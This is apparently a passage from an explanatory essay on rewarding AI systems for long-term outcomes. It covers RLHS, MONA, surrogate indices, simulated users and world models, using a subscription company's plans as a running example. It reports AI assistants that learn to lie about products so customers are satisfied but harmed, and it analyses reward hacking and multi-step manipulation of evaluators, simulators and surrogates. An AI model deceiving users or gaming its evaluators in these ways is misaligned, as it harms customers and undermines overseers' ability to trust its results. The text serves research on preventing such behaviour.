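Developers can train a forecasting model on real results without waiting, by using questions about past events from after its original training data ended. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Benjamin Turtel and colleagues (2025) had a model write different lines of reasoning about the same question, then trained it toward the reasoning that produced forecasts closer to what had happened.

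*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by Metaculus and others, concludes that such training can bring small open models close to the previous generation of commercial models, but not to the best models of the time. One trained model, Foresight-32B, had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model without this training. But tests on past questions can overstate the ability of a model that has already seen the answers. The review cites an experiment in which asking models to pretend not to know the answers left a 52 per cent gap in Brier score.

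A forecaster trained this way is rewarded based on outcomes, but it has little opportunity to manipulate them because the events are over before it makes a forecast. However, it learns to predict recorded outcomes, so training on a flawed measurement such as the subscription company's dashboard would still lead it to rate harmful plans highly. To avoid this, developers would need training cases in which investigators had established the true outcome. The planning system would also have to learn to do its job from the forecaster's scores, and training on Heath's learned approval in the camera experiment mostly failed to achieve this.

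*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses results to teach a different kind of foresight. After a model fails a task, a copy that can see the failed attempt and the correct answer estimates which pitfalls the model should have expected. The model predicts the pitfalls using only what it knew at the start, and training moves its prediction towards the copy's. Adding this to ordinary outcome training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 46.2 to 56.3 per cent, and its success at simulated household tasks from 67.8 to 71.0 per cent. The method also helped a smaller model that almost always failed. Outcome rewards alone taught that model nothing because every attempt got the same score, but with the added training it reached 60.6 per cent success on its training tasks.

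This makes failures more useful, but a failed five-year plan provides no hindsight until the failure appears, whereas the attempts in these experiments could finish quickly. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to expect obstacles to its own success, not harm to other people.

### Grading research plans without running them

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model's research plans without carrying them out, so they did not have to wait for results. They used AI to extract research goals from published papers, along with a grading rubric for each goal. The model wrote plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of it graded them against the rubrics to produce the reward.

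Human experts then spent 225 hours evaluating plans for machine-learning research. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70 per cent of the goals, and approved 84 per cent of the rubrics. Each rubric comes from a paper whose authors had already done the research and knew what had mattered, so it gives the grader some hindsight that the plan alone wouldn't.

Still, the experts judged the plans without seeing them carried out. Their preferences are good evidence that training produced plans experts rate more highly, but how well those ratings correlate with successful research is unknown. Published papers also mostly describe research that worked, and a rubric based on one approach may give a low grade to a better approach its authors never considered.

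### Effects that are easy to miss

None of these studies sorts forecasting errors by type of effect, but we can work out which effects are hardest to foresee. Suppose an AI system proposes that a hospital move all its appointment bookings online. Evaluators will easily predict shorter telephone queues and lower staff costs. They are more likely to miss the patients who give up on the website and fall seriously ill a year later. Some of these patients will go to another hospital's emergency department, and the cost will appear in a budget that nobody thought to check. To foresee this, an evaluator has to predict several steps correctly. If errors are independent, an evaluator with an 80 per cent chance of being right about each of four steps has only a 41 per cent chance of being right about all four.

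Interactions between changes are hard to foresee because there are so many of them. Online booking and shorter appointments might each work well alone, but together they could leave receptionists no time to help patients who booked the wrong kind of visit. A plan with ten changes has 45 pairs, and evaluators who approve the changes one at a time may not consider any of them.

Effects spread thinly over many people are hard to notice even after they happen. If online booking takes patients three minutes longer per appointment, 400,000 appointments a year take up an extra 20,000 hours of their time, yet hardly anyone will complain about three minutes. Detecting an effect of a hundredth of a standard deviation takes about 157,000 people in each group, by the formula used earlier for the number of episodes. Waiting for outcomes helps with delayed effects if somebody measures them, but it won't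 reveal an effect this small for each person in a small sample.

### Recording predictions now and scoring them later

The most direct test would be to record predictions about AI-written plans before anyone carries them out, then score the predictions years later. They would have to be precise, because Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, found that historical long-range forecasts were often too vague to score. It also warned that reliable data on the predicted quantity may no longer exist by the time of scoring. Evaluators should therefore name the measure, the date and the people who will investigate the outcome, and the study's budget should cover that investigation from the start.

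Researchers could get some evidence about foresight over decades without waiting for outcomes, by training a model only on text written before a certain date and asking it to predict what came next. Evans's *Vintage Large Language Models* discusses such models, with cut-off dates from 2019 back to Roman times. But the historical record covers plans that people wrote and chose to carry out, so these tests wouldn't measure how well evaluators judge plans that an AI system has learned to make attractive.

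To test whether training a system to raise evaluators' predictions makes those predictions less accurate, researchers would need plans from the same system before and after that training. Unaided people, people with AI assistants and AI forecasters would each predict the plans' effects after three months, one year and five years. The researchers would then carry out randomly selected plans from each group, including some with low predictions, to find good plans that evaluators underrate. They would compare the results with those in similar places where nothing was done. If the correlation between predictions and true outcomes was 0.5 for the ordinary plans and 0.3 for the optimized ones, carrying out about 275 plans from each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

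## Showing evaluators simulated outcomes

In at least one simple setting, training an AI system to raise evaluators' predictions made those predictions less accurate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on ratings that customers gave at the end of a conversation, and the assistants learned to make customers expect too much from their purchases. The researchers attribute this to relying on evaluators' predictions, which depend partly on what the AI system has just told them. Their proposed method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates what happens next and shows evaluators the result before asking for a rating.

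*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) similarly argues that training on immediate satisfaction can favour instant gratification over people's long-term welfare. In that paper, "myopia" refers to short-sighted ratings, not to the optimization horizon.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define a person's utility as the discounted sum of the rewards they receive after the conversation ends. Let z be the person's state of mind at that point, s the state of the world, and U(s, z) the utility they can expect if they act on z while the world is in state s. Then

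foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the person's own beliefs, b(z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs, W

The person's state of mind appears in both values because it affects what they decide to do. In the foresight value, it also determines which world they imagine. An assistant that falsely says a television has 8K resolution changes b(z), and so raises the foresight value, without changing the television. If the developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's input, the lie can change only what the customer buys, not W.

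This is why an inaccurate simulator can still help. Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and none of the televisions has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant lies and the customer is 90 per cent convinced, the customer expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the lie earns more than the truth, which earns 0. Suppose instead that a simulator reports the outcome and gets the resolution wrong one time in five, whatever the assistant said. The lie then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. In this example, honesty earns more than lying as long as the simulator is right more than half the time.

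The argument is weaker if the simulator's errors follow a pattern. If the simulator always overrates one brand, training would reward the assistant for steering customers to that brand. Training can reinforce behavior that exploits these existing errors even if the assistant can't use persuasion to cause new ones.

Liang and colleagues also calculated how far ahead a simulation needs to run. If it covers N steps, what it leaves out can change the comparison between two conversations by at most

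γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With monthly steps and a discount factor of 0.9, a one-year simulation leaves out at most about 25 per cent of the possible range of utility, and a three-year simulation about 2 per cent. The bound doesn't cover mistakes within the simulated period, which for most plans are likely to be the larger problem.

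### How the training works

The researchers built three advice settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and a choice of courses. In each, the assistant could see a table with the price and eight features of each of three options, but the customer could not. Some entries were "not specified", so the assistant could guess or invent the missing details.

1. A simulated customer with one absolute requirement talks to the assistants of two stores.
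2. The customer decides in each store whether to take option A, B or C or to leave with nothing.
3. The simulator reports the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
4. The evaluator considers the conversations and the results, then says which store gave the better service.

Training then makes conversations like the preferred one more likely. Without the third step, this is ordinary training on immediate feedback.

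With partial hindsight, the evaluator learns only about the option the customer chose, as a real buyer would. With oracle hindsight, the evaluator sees full information about every option. Liang and colleagues report a case in which partial hindsight failed. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant said that only option A, at $950, had them, although option B also had them and sold for $770. The customer bought A, the simulator confirmed that it had adjustable racks, and the result gave the evaluator no reason to complain. Partial hindsight discourages false statements about the chosen product more than it discourages silence about the alternatives.

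Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, acted as the customer, the evaluator and the simulator. The assistants were the much smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers collected 11,000 pairs of conversations for each setting, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation.

### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

To measure true utility, the researchers scored buying nothing as 0 and buying something that lacked the required feature as −1. For a suitable purchase, they divided the price of the cheapest suitable option by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

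During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell. The table shows Llama-2-7B's scores in the marketplace after training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback during training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
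| Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement and would have done better to buy nothing. With DPO, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons, utility under immediate feedback was somewhat higher, at −0.51. The last row supports the claim about inaccurate simulators, since replacing the 70B model with one a tenth of its size lowered utility by only 0.06.

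In the human study, 200 people shopped in ten marketplace scenarios with a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on one of the two kinds of feedback. They rated the assistant after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Feedback during training | Rating before result (1–5) | Rating after result (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
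| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first column is worrying because people couldn't tell the two assistants apart when developers usually ask for ratings. However, the participants were acting out a requirement that the researchers had assigned, half of them finished within five minutes, and the "long-term" result was a line of text about a product they would never own.

The effects carried over to other tasks, although the researchers had fine-tuned the models only on shopping. On HaluEval, a test of recognizing made-up statements, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering was 57 per cent before training, 50 per cent after training on immediate feedback and 58 per cent after RLHS. On TrustLLM's hallucination tasks, average accuracy was 44 per cent before training, 43 per cent after immediate feedback and 50 per cent after RLHS. Sycophancy scores, where lower is better,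 changed little, from 0.685 before training to 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after RLHS.

### Does hindsight bring back multi-step hacking?

In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues argue against using RLHS for systems far more capable than people. In their terms, a false claim about a television is a single-step hack, which MONA can't prevent. They would rather address such hacks by helping evaluators judge better. They argue that showing evaluators outcomes makes multi-step hacks possible again, as happened in the loan task when approval came from a frozen model's decisions.

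They distinguish simulations by who finishes the task. If evaluators finish it, the AI system gains nothing from hacks they would almost never complete, but it can still nudge them into completing one without realizing it. If the system finishes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are about the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator is slightly safer, because the system gets no reward for exploiting features of the real world that the simulator lacks. Liang and colleagues also see some safety in an imperfect simulator, but their reason is that the system can't influence the simulator's errors.

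The experiments isolate different failures. In the shopping tasks, customers had false beliefs, but the researchers scored outcomes correctly, and nothing an assistant said could change a product's features, such as a television's resolution. In the loan task, no evaluator had a false belief about the result, but the reward was wrong because the researchers had built the data so that discrimination increased it. Showing evaluators the outcome corrects false beliefs but doesn't fix a bad reward, so both teams' conclusions can hold for the tasks they tested.

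They disagree about long plans, which may have both problems. For these plans, the answer depends on what the simulation shows. A discriminatory summary will look excellent to an evaluator who sees only that the applicant repaid the loan, but not to one who also sees the same application with a different nationality and the opposite decision. However, somebody has to think of running that second simulation, which takes some of the foresight that hindsight was supposed to make unnecessary.

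*Position* (2026), which argues against training AI on people's raw approval, favors evaluating outcomes. A system can game approval by producing whatever the rater likes, while outcome evaluation leaves only "the narrower gap between the outcome and its measurement". That gap can still cause large errors, and it accounts for the entire 14-point error for the obscured cancellation page.

A useful combined experiment would give the shopping assistant an earlier step in which it can edit the product table that the simulator reads. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, an assistant rewarded for simulated outcomes over the whole episode would learn to edit the table, but one trained with MONA would not, as long as its evaluator saw no purpose in the edit.

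### The subscription plans in a simulator

In the shopping tasks, the simulator could look up the television's resolution in a table, and RLHS passed this fact to an evaluator who didn't have it. There is no such table for a redesign that hasn't happened yet. To correct the evaluators' prediction of +4 for plan A, the simulator would have to predict that subscribers will tire of the novelty and miss the removed features. If it was trained on the same enthusiastic announcements that shaped the evaluators' view of redesigns, it will simulate delighted customers, and the evaluators' prediction will seem confirmed. For a plan like this, RLHS mostly replaces one forecast with another, so its value depends on whether the simulator forecasts better than the evaluators.

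Simulated outcomes could make the evaluators' judgment of plan C worse. They had already rated it at −5 before seeing a simulation. If the simulator reproduces the company's dashboard, it will show a gain of 6, and evaluators who trust it may drop a correct objection. The simulation reveals the plan's harm only if it follows the people who tried to cancel and shows how much they kept paying.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to look for such people. A language model reads a piece of advice and lists events that could follow from it, then events that could follow from those. It labels each event with a likelihood, a severity and a time scale of days, months or years. For the most important events, it identifies the groups affected and describes their likely concerns from their point of view. The advising model rewrites its answer using this feedback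 and is trained to produce answers like the rewritten ones more often. The method improved results by over 20 per cent on 100 requests with indirect harms, and its answers won more than 70 per cent of comparisons on existing safety tests. These comparisons rated the answers and did not test whether the projected events would have happened.

Sun and colleagues point out that the simulator only predicts events, so it doesn't need good values. But it does need to report all the events it predicts. A simulator that predicted the harm to trapped customers and left it out would be as misleading as the dashboard.

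Long plans also weaken the main protection in RLHS. Developers can keep a sales conversation out of the simulator's input, but the simulator needs the plan as input to predict its effects. The system that writes the plan can describe the obscured cancellation page as "a simplified account menu". Another model could first reduce the plan to a bare list of actions, which would remove the persuasive wording but not actions that happen to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query to the simulator may not be enough for multi-stage processes.

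### Training on predicted results

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to make such predictions, notes that DreamerV3 and its successor Dreamer 4 already trained agents entirely inside learned world models. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) measured the savings and drawbacks of this approach for language-model agents.

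The researchers' agents wrote programs for machine-learning competitions. Running every program takes most of the computing in ordinary training, so the researchers had an untrained copy of the agent's model read each program and predict its score. The table shows average leaderboard percentiles for the larger of two agents.

| Reward during training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
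| No training | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real scores | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predicted scores only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predicted scores, corrected with about 10% real ones | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Using 28 per cent of the computing, predicted scores alone gave about 70 per cent of the improvement on the first benchmark and 56 per cent on the second.

Yang and colleagues split the predicted score into three parts:

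predicted score = true score + bias + noise

Averaging does not remove the bias, just as it does not remove errors that evaluators share. If the bias is never larger than B, their bound on the gap between the trained agent and the best possible one contains a term proportional to B², which neither longer training nor smaller training steps reduce. They therefore ran about a tenth of the groups of programs for real and used the results to fit a curve from predicted to true scores, refitting it throughout training. They also gave the real scores more weight when the predictions became less reliable. Mixing in the same share of real scores without these corrections gave 16.8 and 29.5, worse than using real scores throughout.

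The curve never gives a lower value to a higher prediction, so it can shrink a false advantage to nothing but can't reverse it. If the simulator scores plan C above plan B, only the real results can put B ahead. The real results also arrived during training, which wouldn't happen with a year-long plan.

Other researchers measure the simulators directly. The simplest test compares each predicted response with the real one. *From Word to World* (2025) adds a test of whole sequences, in which researchers replay the actions an agent chose inside the simulator in the real environment. They divide the success rate of the replayed actions by that of an agent working in the real environment from the start. If replayed actions succeed 45 per cent of the time and the agent normally succeeds 60 per cent, the ratio is 0.75. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) scores the accuracy of predictions separately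 from their usefulness to an agent choosing among five possible actions.

According to *GlobeBench* (2026), simulators sometimes invent a rule and block an action that the real environment would have accepted, so the agent never learns that the action works. The opposite error, letting a bad plan succeed, is more dangerous because training then reinforces the plan. *EnvSimBench* (2026) reports that few researchers have examined whether language models simulate environments well enough to train agents in them. Most businesses and hospitals have many unwritten rules, and *EnvSimBench* states that its results may not transfer to such environments or to those with no real execution to compare with.

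### Simulated customers complain too little

Predicting what a company's customers will do means simulating people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent and compared these people with 31 language models playing the same customers. They scored similarity out of 100, combining behaviour, success rates and ratings. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best model scored 76.0.

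The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, showed little real frustration, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the service too highly, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18 per cent of the scale. These are older models now, but more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, so newer ones may still behave differently from real customers. This is the worst kind of error for plan C, because a simulated subscriber who can't find the cancellation page and calmly does something else will leave no trace of the harm.

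Errors also differ between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated shoppers were least realistic for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer, a larger difference than many of the plans on a company's list would make.

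Liang and colleagues found much closer agreement. When 30 people judged each of ten shopping scenarios, the majority preferred the same store as the language model every time, and the model's purchases matched people's in 95 per cent of cases. But a single absolute requirement leaves little room for disagreement, and ten scenarios is a small sample. A model that agreed with the majority only 80 per cent of the time would still match all ten about once in nine attempts. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), which also simulates customers of shopping assistants, says that earlier work of this kind lacked data from diverse real participants.

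Tests of simulated users can miss a bias toward one agent, which matters a great deal for training. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of three sets of tests detected the bias. Language models sometimes prefer their own output, so the risk is greatest when the same model writes the plans and plays the customers. Developers could check for this bias by having several unrelated models play the customers and seeing whether the ranking of the plans changes.

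## Checking part of the outcome after a delay

A company can carry out the first three months of a plan and measure the results rather than simulate them. It then has to predict only the remaining months, and it can give the reward in spring instead of the following winter. This compromise works if early results predict late ones and continue to do so once an AI system is trying to improve the early results.

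### Observed rewards plus a predicted remainder

Reinforcement learning has its own version of this compromise. The n-step return adds up the rewards from the first n steps and uses the value function V, the estimate of expected return, for everything after that:

n-step return = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

Here sₙ is the situation after n steps. If n covers the whole episode, the prediction drops out and only observed rewards remain.

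When n is small, the return depends heavily on V, so a systematic error in V biases it. Increasing n brings more chance events into the return, which raises its variance. Suppose each step lasts a month, γ is 0.9, and the monthly rewards are independent, each with a variance of 1.

| Months observed | Share of V's error that remains | Variance of the observed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.0 |
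| 3 | 73% | 2.5 |
| 12 | 28% | 4.8 |

Averaging over many episodes reduces the variance but not the bias, so developers with thousands of episodes can use a large n. Those with a few dozen may do better with a small n, even if the delay doesn't matter to them.

The λ-return avoids the choice of a single n by averaging all the n-step returns. If Gₙ is the n-step return and λ is a number between 0 and 1,

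λ-return = (1 − λ)(G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + …)

When an episode ends, the remaining weight goes to its full observed return. The weighting ranges from only the one-step return at λ = 0 to only the full return at λ = 1. At λ = 0.8, the returns for one to three months together get 49 per cent of the weight, and those for up to twelve months get 93 per cent. Training can begin after the first month and be corrected as more rewards arrive.

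Neither return protects against manipulation, because training fits V to later rewards. If hiding the cancellation page leads to high retention figures in December, V will assign a high value to the situation in March, and training will reinforce the action that led to it. An n-step return with a small n therefore still has the optimization horizon of the whole episode.

Fitting V also requires some twelve-month results. A company with a new AI system has none from that system, but it may have years of older customer records. Economists and medical researchers use older records to predict a treatment's late effects from its early ones.

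### The surrogate index

A surrogate is an early measurement used to predict a later outcome. For example, a cancer trial might use tumour size to predict survival. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several surrogates into one prediction. They use an experiment that records who was treated and their surrogates, and a separate set of older records that contains the same surrogates and the final outcome. The older records don't need to show who was treated.

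1. In the older records, researchers fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the early measurements and people's initial characteristics. The model's prediction is the surrogate index.
2. They calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and subtract the control group's average from the treated group's.

In an invented example, a school wants to know whether smaller classes will help more pupils graduate. In older records, the graduation rate is 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise the mathematics score by 5 points and the reading score by 3, the estimated effect on graduation is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8 percentage points.

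The method assumes that the experiment assigned the treatment at random, or that researchers can adjust for how it was assigned. It also assumes surrogacy, which means that the early measurements account for the whole effect. Once we know a pupil's scores and background, knowing their class size must not help us predict whether they will graduate. Smaller classes might break this assumption by teaching pupils persistence, which the tests don't measure. The same early measurements must also predict the same final outcome in both data sets, an assumption that Athey and colleagues call comparability. They prove that researchers can't use the two data sets to check whether these assumptions hold, since neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome.

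*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the index can mislead if a hidden factor influences both early and late outcomes, even when the whole effect passes through the early measurements. For example, people with a lot of free time use a service heavily now and will probably do so next year. Their records make it look as if getting other people to use the service more this month would keep them as customers, when it might only annoy them.

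### Nine years of job training

Athey and colleagues tested their method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In an experiment in Riverside, researchers assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed both groups for nine years. Over that period, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

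Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and tried to recover that figure from the early ones. They fitted the index to 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using data on who had taken part in the programme there. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate that assumes the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters observed | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
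|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the naive estimate after six quarters was almost twice the true figure. The index came within 0.3 points of the true figure because it drew on records from the other counties, where having a job early on only weakly predicted employment years later. It estimated an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, compared with $249 in the full data. This was a hard test because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other sites put more emphasis on training.

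But the nine-year results were needed to show that six quarters were enough. An official with only two quarters of data would have estimated about half the true effect and could not have known that four more quarters would correct the estimate. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies, so that later researchers know how long to wait. This is practical for job training, where many programmes resemble one another, but an AI system's plans may have no such precedents.

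### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Netflix would have made the same decisions with a surrogate index as by waiting for the full results. The A/B tests compared 1,098 changes to the company's personalization algorithms with the existing versions. The researchers predicted each user's average outcome over 63 days from its values in the first 14 days, then compared the conclusions from these predictions with those from the full 63 days of data.

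The statistical conclusions from the index and the 63-day results agreed about 95 per cent of the time. Much of this agreement is unsurprising, because about 79 per cent of the changes had no statistically significant effect after 63 days, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have matched that often. Launch decisions are more informative. Of the changes that qualified for launch on the index, 79 per cent also qualified on the 63-day results. These were 65 per cent of all the changes that qualified on the 63-day results. None of the changes that qualified on the index turned out to be significantly harmful.

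A company that finds only 65 per cent of its good changes has to test about 53 per cent more changes to gain as much as one that finds them all. Shortening each test from two months to two weeks allows up to four times as many tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the faster cycle is probably better, provided that extra tests cost little and their gains add up. The same reasoning supports early rewards for AI systems, which learn more from four rounds of slightly worse feedback than from one round of better feedback. However, 63 days is a short wait compared with a year, and nobody had trained a system to raise the 14-day index.

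*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that an effect rarely changes from good to bad, or from bad to good, between the short and the long run. Microsoft researchers had looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, and found none.

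The exceptions include changes to the quality of content, some pricing experiments, and games that press players for money until they leave. Facebook switched off several quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after one month but less active after two years. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. Both companies would have made the wrong choice if they had relied on the early figures alone. Such cases may be rare among changes that engineers propose, but a system trained to raise early figures will search for them.

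### Training against a surrogate

Athey and colleagues illustrate the problem with online advertisements. In records of informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks are a useful surrogate for sales. If a company chooses advertisements by their clicks, it will end up with clickbait, which attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product. "Teaching to the test" in schools works the same way. An expert at the workshop warned of a similar risk. A company might find that activity on day 7 correlates with activity on day 60, then try to raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, which could break the correlation.

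Training breaks both assumptions of the index. It violates surrogacy by making plans that raise the surrogate without raising the final outcome more common. It also produces plans unlike any in the older records, so comparability fails too. Athey and colleagues show that if comparability holds and the part of the effect that bypasses the surrogates is at most c, the index is wrong by at most c. For a collection of ordinary plans, c may be small, but rewarding a system by the index encourages plans that make c as large as possible.

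Suppose the subscription company's records show that each extra customer per 100 kept at three months is associated with 0.9 extra customers at twelve months. An AI system proposes a three-month discount that keeps 6 more customers per 100 until it ends, and none after that. The index predicts a twelve-month gain of 5.4 from the discount and 1.8 from the billing reminders, so training favours the discount. The company could add a second surrogate, such as how many people still use the service each week. This would reveal the problem if customers were paying for the discounted service without using it. But it would also give the system a new target, and a capable system might find a plan that raises both surrogates without improving retention at twelve months.

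Older records are least reliable for the plans that training favours. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad. The long-run data contain few extreme early results, so a model fitted to them must extrapolate to predict what such results lead to. The usual confidence intervals for an index don't include this uncertainty, so the prediction can look more precise than it is.

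Some optimization against an index can still be useful. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares targeting policies learned from a surrogate index, from the first six months' revenue and from the true 18-month revenue. The policy that optimized early revenue did not detectably outperform the existing policy. Sigerson and colleagues report that policies learned from an index and from true long-run outcomes have given similar results, though the test comparing them had little statistical power. A system that writes its own plans has far more ways to exploit the index than a targeting policy does, because it can invent the intervention as well as decide who gets it.

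A surrogate can perfectly predict a later measure that is itself the wrong target. The obscured cancellation page raises the dashboard's figure by 5 at three months and by 6 at twelve, so the early figure predicts the late one well, but neither includes the harm to customers.

### Waiting before approving an action

In his 2020 argument with Shah, Ngo called another compromise "semi-myopia". Training still rewards each action only with its own score, but evaluators see some results, or even the whole episode, before scoring it. In Ngo's email example, they would read the reply first. Shah had pointed out that one-step training allows this.

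Ngo thought this would remove part of the handicap of foresight rewards, since evaluators would no longer have to predict what they could observe. But he argued that it also restores the incentive to manipulate. Suppose a system takes ten actions that together convince the evaluators that the final situation is excellent when it isn't. Looking back, the evaluators see that all ten actions contributed and approve each one. Training then reinforces all ten, just as ordinary reinforcement learning would after a high reward for the tenth. Although the training method no longer passes credit back from later results to earlier actions, the evaluators' approvals do.

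Shah agreed that if the worry is manipulation over N actions, evaluators should judge the system before it takes N actions. That limits the method to short delays, and nobody knows in advance how many actions a manipulation will take.

Unlike an automatic calculation, evaluators can refuse to pass credit back. If the subscription company moved its cancellation link in spring and closed the telephone line in autumn, an evaluator reviewing the year might notice that the two changes make sense together only as a way to trap customers, and mark both down. Seeing the results helps here because the evaluator can still recognize the purpose of the plan. Ngo's argument applies where the manipulation has worked, and waiting longer gives the system more chances to make it work.

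### MONA with a longer horizon

Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that lies between one-step training and ordinary reinforcement learning. Training counts an action's immediate reward and the rewards from the next M steps, then adds the evaluator's approval at the end of that stretch:

rᴵ₀ + γrᴵ₁ + … + γᴹrᴵ_M + rᴬ

This closely resembles an n-step return, with approval in place of the value estimate V. The replacement changes the incentives because V estimates later rewards, including those from hacks, while approval reflects what an evaluator expects and endorses. If the approval doesn't depend on observed results, rewards beyond the window don't directly influence the action.

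Rewards more than M steps after an action can still influence it indirectly. With monthly steps and M = 1, January's action receives credit for February's reward. But March's reward influences what the system does in February, which affects February's reward and therefore the credit January's action receives. Farquhar and colleagues describe the resulting dynamics as hard to predict but probably more benign than those of ordinary training. They also note that a system may begin a hack longer than M steps by accident if the preparation happens to earn a high reward within M steps.

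In the camera experiment, longer horizons improved performance but also made hacking more common. The subscription company would face the same trade-off. With monthly steps and M = 3, the system gets credit for customers who stay because of a reminder sent two months earlier. Figures from autumn don't directly reinforce a change made in spring. But if the system moves the cancellation link in March and closes the telephone line in April, both changes fall inside the window, and training reinforces them together. A longer horizon is safest when an external constraint, such as a legal notice period, makes a hack slow to prepare. It protects much less when the system can prepare the hack faster.

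### A weighted average never chooses the best plan

The subscription company could combine the evaluators' prediction with the three-month measurement by giving the prediction a weight w and the measurement a weight 1 − w. The scores for the three plans are then

- A, the redesign: 4w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 3w
- B, the billing reminders: 1w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − w
- C, the obscured cancellation page: −5w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 10w

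Plan B ranks above plan A only if w is below 0.25, and above plan C only if w is above 0.33. No weight satisfies both conditions, so plan B never ranks first, even though it is the best plan.

| Weight on the prediction | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | C |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 | C |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | C |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | A |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | −5.0 | A |

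A weighted average favours plans that do extremely well on one score, and plan B is only moderately good on both. Its three-month result is 2, and it would have to be above 2.33 for plan B to have the highest average at even one weight. Waiting longer also helps plan B, which has the highest average at every weight between 0.33 and 0.57 when the twelve-month measurements are used, because by then subscribers have tired of the redesign. The three-month check comes too early to count heavily against plan A, and the prediction has to outweigh a large false gain from plan C.

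*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives the best weight for a similar problem, in which a company combines a quick measurement with the result it ultimately cares about. The quick measurement should get more weight the more closely its true effects tracked those on the final result in past experiments. In simulations, the blend did significantly better than either measurement alone. This method handles scattered errors well, but an average across ordinary past plans doesn't reveal that the dashboard is wrong about plan C by 13 points at three months.

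### Letting evaluators veto a plan

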